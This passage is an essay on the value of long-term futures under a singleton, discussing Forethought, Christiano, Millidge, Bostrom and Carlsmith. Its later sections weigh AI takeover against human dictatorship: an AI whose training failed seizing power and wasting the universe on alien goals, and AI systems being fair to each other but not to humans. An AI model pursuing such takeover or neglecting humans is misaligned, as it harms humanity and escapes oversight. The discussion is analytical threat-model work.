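A singleton that wanted something besides more power would eventually spend its resources on that goal. But if it used a galaxy only to calculate pi, most people would gain nothing. How much they lost would depend on how the value of a future grows with the resources spent on it.

### When 1 per cent goes to things people value

Suppose a singleton controls 20 billion galaxies, which is roughly how many we could ever affect, according to Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025). It uses 1 per cent of them, or 200 million, for happy lives and the rest to calculate pi, which people find neither good nor bad.

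If value grows in proportion to resources, this future is only 1 per cent as good as it could have been. But someone might think that each additional galaxy of happy lives matters less than the one before. Suppose, for example, that *x* galaxies achieve a share of the greatest possible value equal to

*x*/(*x* + 20,000).

The first 20,000 galaxies then achieve half of that value, and the first 200 million achieve 99.99 per cent of it, so the singleton loses almost nothing by using the rest to calculate pi.

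Suppose some of the other galaxies contain suffering, and a galaxy of suffering is as bad as a galaxy of happy lives is good. Someone whose values level off could apply the formula to the happy lives and the suffering separately, then subtract the result for suffering from the result for happy lives. Or they could subtract the number of galaxies of suffering from the number of happy ones first, then apply the formula to what remains. The table shows how good the future is as a share of the best possible one, where zero means no better than an empty universe.

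| Galaxies of suffering | Value in proportion to resources | Levels off, counted separately | Levels off, counted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 50% | 99.99% |
| 2 million | 0.99% | 1% | 99.99% |
| 200 million | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 400 million | −1% | Just below 0% | −99.99% |

If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, two million galaxies of suffering make little difference to a future with two hundred million happy ones. But if happy and suffering galaxies are counted separately, the same suffering makes an otherwise nearly perfect future nearly worthless.

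Counting them together avoids this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that it can make tiny changes enormously important. With 200 million galaxies of each kind, ending the suffering in just 20,000 of them would raise the value of the future from zero to 50 per cent. Counting them separately means that going from 200 million galaxies of suffering to 400 million barely matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill find any such limit on how bad things can get implausible, because making a terrible future bigger would always make it worse. But if only the value of good things levels off, enough suffering would outweigh any number of happy lives.

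### How narrow the target is

*No Easy Eutopia* defines a "mostly-great" future as one at least half as good as the best humanity could realistically achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, on most plausible moral views, few likely futures would meet this standard unless people deliberately aimed for it.

"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, nature recovers, and almost nothing suffers. If value is proportional to resources, this future achieves a tiny fraction of the value that was possible. Even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of it.

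A limit on value brings a modest utopia close to the best future only if the limit applies to humanity's own contribution and is low enough to reach. If it applies to the whole universe, including aliens we will never meet, humanity can probably add only a little to a very large total. Over such a small range, the curve relating value to resources is almost straight, so value is again roughly proportional to the resources we use well.

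A civilisation could use more galaxies and still use them badly, in ways its citizens never noticed. It might treat conscious software as property. It might create blissful minds with no friendships or knowledge when those were what made life worth living, or support rich, varied lives when simple bliss was all that mattered.

In a simple model, the value of a future is the product of several such factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has about 3 per cent of the maximum value, and only about 1 in 1,300 has more than half. But the model assumes that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also get the other questions right, which would make good futures more common than the model implies.

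The meaning of "half as good" also depends on which gambles are worth taking. The common-sense utopia is less than half as good as the best future if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than the utopia for certain. Many people would refuse that gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. A future can also be wonderful for everyone in it and still be only a small fraction as good as the best one.

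A narrow target may not be hard to hit if people aim at it. Few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers want to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the same two authors, asks whether anyone would aim at a great future and have the power to reach it. MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it might be. After considering these arguments, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

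### Whether patience favours good values

In 2013 Christiano argued that selection favours patience. People who save become richer than people who spend, like Ramsey's thrifty families, and people who care about the next century use their political influence to shape it. Influence should therefore pass to those who care about the long run, many of whom are altruists. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, sets out the argument as three premises:

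1. The people who care most about the distant future will have the most influence over it.
2. Their values are, on the whole, only modestly worse than Christiano's own, as Christiano would judge them.
3. If people with such values shape the future, it will be good.

History hasn't obviously worked this way. Christiano thought this was because patient people couldn't reliably pass on their values, either to their children, who formed their own, or to foundations, which had to hire staff from the general population. Machines that can copy their goals accurately would remove this obstacle.

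Crawford tests the argument with a model from evolutionary game theory. If a group makes up a share *x* of the population and spreads at a rate *f*, while the average rate is *f*̄, its share changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f*̄).

Suppose patient people with good values start at 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, while people who care only about the near future spread at a rate of 1. After ten years, the patient group makes up about 60 per cent.

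Crawford then adds patient fanatics, who start at only 0.2 per cent but spread at a rate of 1.8. The share of people with good values peaks at just over 20 per cent after about eight years. On the same figures, the fanatics would make up about 99 per cent by year 20. Crawford grants that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage for ever, but sees no good reason to expect that people with good values will always spread faster. Fanatical movements have grown quickly in times of fear and crisis, as Nazism did in the 1930s.

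Crawford objects to the first premise because careful people may hesitate. People who worry about the next million years have reason to avoid drastic and irreversible decisions, especially if they might later change their minds about what is good. But a person who only wants to win the next election may rebuild a country's institutions without such worries, and the results may last. The third premise can fail because even patient altruists might build an AI system that doesn't share their values, or one that permanently preserves values they would have rejected after more thought.

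Patience affects when a power spends its resources, but has little to do with what it spends them on. A ruler who wants a galaxy full of statues of himself can be as patient as an altruist. Selection for patience also takes time, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that patient groups may never overtake the others if people make the main decisions soon and those decisions last. Christiano's argument is therefore most relevant to a singleton that forms slowly, or one that lets its members' savings determine how much influence they have.

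### Whether everyone would come to agree

Some people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would probably produce a great future. In their view, a dictator with superintelligent advisers would work out what was truly good, come to want it, and bring it about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that humans would value what the resources are spent on. People today agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but mostly because these are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to choose between final goals, and new technology will let them pursue those goals much further. They compare this to a walk. Two people who start together and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

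If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, good advisers might discover them, but those truths might seem so strange that nobody would want to act on them. If there are no such truths, different people would have no particular reason to arrive at the same detailed view. Even two people who both wanted to create as much happiness as possible could still disagree about which experiences were best and which kinds of mind produced them most efficiently.

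In *Consciousness and Competition*, a ForeCast podcast conversation with Carlsmith, the interviewer suggested that a power that had seized every star could relax and reflect on what was good. Carlsmith replied that this depends on how much competition has already changed that power. If caring about goodness is even a slight handicap, a long enough contest may produce a winner that understands what is good but has no desire to do it.

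Wealth might make people more generous. Most people can satisfy their selfish wants with a limited amount of money, so someone who owned a galaxy might give nearly all of it to good causes. But some selfish wants have no limit, and a person might want ever more copies of themselves or as many galaxies as they could collect. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that the world's billionaires own about 16 trillion dollars. At a return of 5 per cent they would earn 800 billion a year, but they give away only about 50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income.

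### Bargains between people who disagree

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way and don't care about other galaxies, while a small minority wants as many happy lives as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes everything else, both get almost all of what they want.

Trade helps much less when both sides want every galaxy for different purposes. They might find a use that satisfies both, such as creating people who are blissful and wise, but two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods probably couldn't find one.

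Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes a bargain that can work even then. A million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own simulations. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, there are a million galaxies that everyone values, and each person is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

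In general, if people value the shared good *m* times as much as their private one, the bargain is worthwhile for a group of *N* equal owners when

*N* × *m* > 1.

With *m* at one thousandth, more than a thousand owners are needed. A dictator who owned all million galaxies would have *N* = 1 and would fill them with simulations of himself. He might still choose civilisations if he thought that similar rulers in unreachable parts of the universe would probably make the same choice, but that reasoning depends on a disputed theory of decision-making.

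Each owner would do even better by keeping their own simulations and letting everyone else create civilisations. Forethought therefore thinks such goods would probably need a government that could tax its citizens to pay for them, which a democratic singleton could do. The argument also assumes that people value the two goods in proportion to their quantity. Someone who always spent a fixed share of their budget on simulations wouldn't change that share, however good the bargain. The shared goal might also be worthless or cruel.

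Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover handed over some galaxies. If value levels off and suffering counts separately, carrying out such threats in only 20,000 galaxies would eliminate half the value in the example above. A singleton could try to outlaw threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that a legal system that reliably prevented them would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

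They also warn that trade is less likely to help if only a few people hold power, because those few may not include anyone with the best moral views. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how much this matters. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people would devote distant galaxies to the best possible use, another 1 in 10,000 would want all of those galaxies for an incompatible use, and everyone else would be happy with the Milky Way and its neighbours. If only one of the first two types is among those in power, it gets all the distant galaxies. If both are, they split the galaxies equally.

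If one random person rules, the expected share of those galaxies that is well used is only 0.01 per cent. It rises to about 1 per cent with 100 rulers, 43 per cent with 10,000 and 50 per cent with a million. After that, additional rulers hardly help, and they may even do harm if one person in a very large group wants to destroy everything and has the means. In Forethought's models, which allow for this and other effects of diversity, the best number of rulers is somewhere between 10,000 and a million. All these rates are guesses, and they assume that the rulers differ as much as people picked at random do, which a group of generals who seized power together probably wouldn't.

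### Power without equals

If, as Millidge argues, kindness and fairness arose among people of roughly equal power, a singleton removes the conditions that sustained them. Envy, for example, made people resist anyone who became much stronger than the rest, but it can't restrain a ruler nobody can challenge.

But a value can outlast the conditions that produced it. One commenter on the talk distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from cooperating because it is useful. Only the first motive remains when cooperation stops being useful. A singleton that began with kindness as a final goal, and could preserve its goals, wouldn't need equals to keep it kind. Millidge's argument is more worrying if the singleton was kind only because it had to be.

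Equality among powerful agents also does little for weaker ones. Another commenter pointed out that humans cooperate with one another but have treated other animals very differently. AI systems of similar strength might likewise be fair to each other but not to humans. Millidge agreed that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness and claimed only that it can.

Millidge also describes a way for a singleton to form without conquest. Many minds might merge because a larger one can coordinate its parts more easily. Each would join only if it were offered something it wanted, so the merged mind would have a mixture of its members' values. Humans might get a share of the resources this way, but with only 1 per cent of the bargaining power, they might get only 1 per cent.

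A singleton also has no neighbours to correct its mistakes, and Bostrom warns that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation does. Suppose a world government has a 10 per cent chance of permanently turning bad, and ten equal, independent states each have the same chance. On average, a tenth of the world turns bad in either case. But the chance that the whole world does is 10 per cent with one government and 1 in 10 billion with ten states.

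Dividing the world among independent states doesn't improve the average result for someone who values every galaxy equally, but it is a great improvement for someone who would be nearly satisfied if one state in ten did well. Both people gain if good states can also help bad ones recover. But independent states might waste resources competing, so Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. This would help only if the central power was willing to learn from them.

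Carlsmith also worries about stagnation. In the ForeCast interview, he said that shutting down competition would protect existing arrangements from pressure and accountability, even though humanity still has much moral progress to make. He wants some forms of competition to continue so that people can discover things they would rather not know.

### A dictator, an AI and a democracy

Forethought's models treat a lone ruler as a random person, but someone who takes over the world probably isn't typical. In the Forethought research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson expects such a person to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. A dictator might also be sadistic or want revenge, and might be surrounded by people too frightened to disagree.

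Secure power could make a dictator kinder, since much past cruelty served to defeat rivals or take other people's wealth. A ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less reason to be cruel, and could make billions of people rich at almost no cost to himself. He would probably also enjoy some familiar things, such as friendship and games. These are reasons to expect life on Earth to be pleasant, but not to expect him to use the 20 billion other galaxies well.

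An AI that took over might have much stranger goals. Davidson thought the AI systems of the time were kinder and more patient than most people, because their developers had trained them to be. But if an AI seized power, its training would have at least partly failed. Future systems might also learn mainly from automated tasks that reward finishing work quickly and using resources efficiently. An AI with those goals could waste most of the universe. Davidson still leaned towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, partly because an AI with alien goals would be less likely to hurt people out of spite.

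Whether a dictator's future or an AI's is worse can depend on how value is counted. For example, a dictator might fill 2 billion galaxies with happy lives but use 2 million to torment simulations of his old enemies, while an AI might fill only 200 million with happy lives and use the rest for something neutral. If value is proportional to resources, the dictator's future is about ten times as good as the AI's. If value levels off as resources grow and suffering counts separately, the dictator's future is worth about 1 per cent of the maximum and the AI's 99.99 per cent.

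A democratic world order would represent more moral views than either, and its citizens could bargain with each other and fund shared goals through taxes. It would also be less likely to carry out one person's revenge. But a majority could ban something that a minority considered the most valuable thing in the world. Voters might also choose policies to show loyalty to their own group instead of thinking about how to use distant galaxies.

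Democracies have been best at correcting wrongs against people who could protest. Chickens can't protest, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might be in the same position if their designers made them unable to complain. Giving them votes would protect them, but they could soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster in the view of anyone who thinks human values are especially important. If a democracy gave digital minds no protection and their suffering outweighed its citizens' happiness, its future would be worse than that of an AI that only calculated pi.
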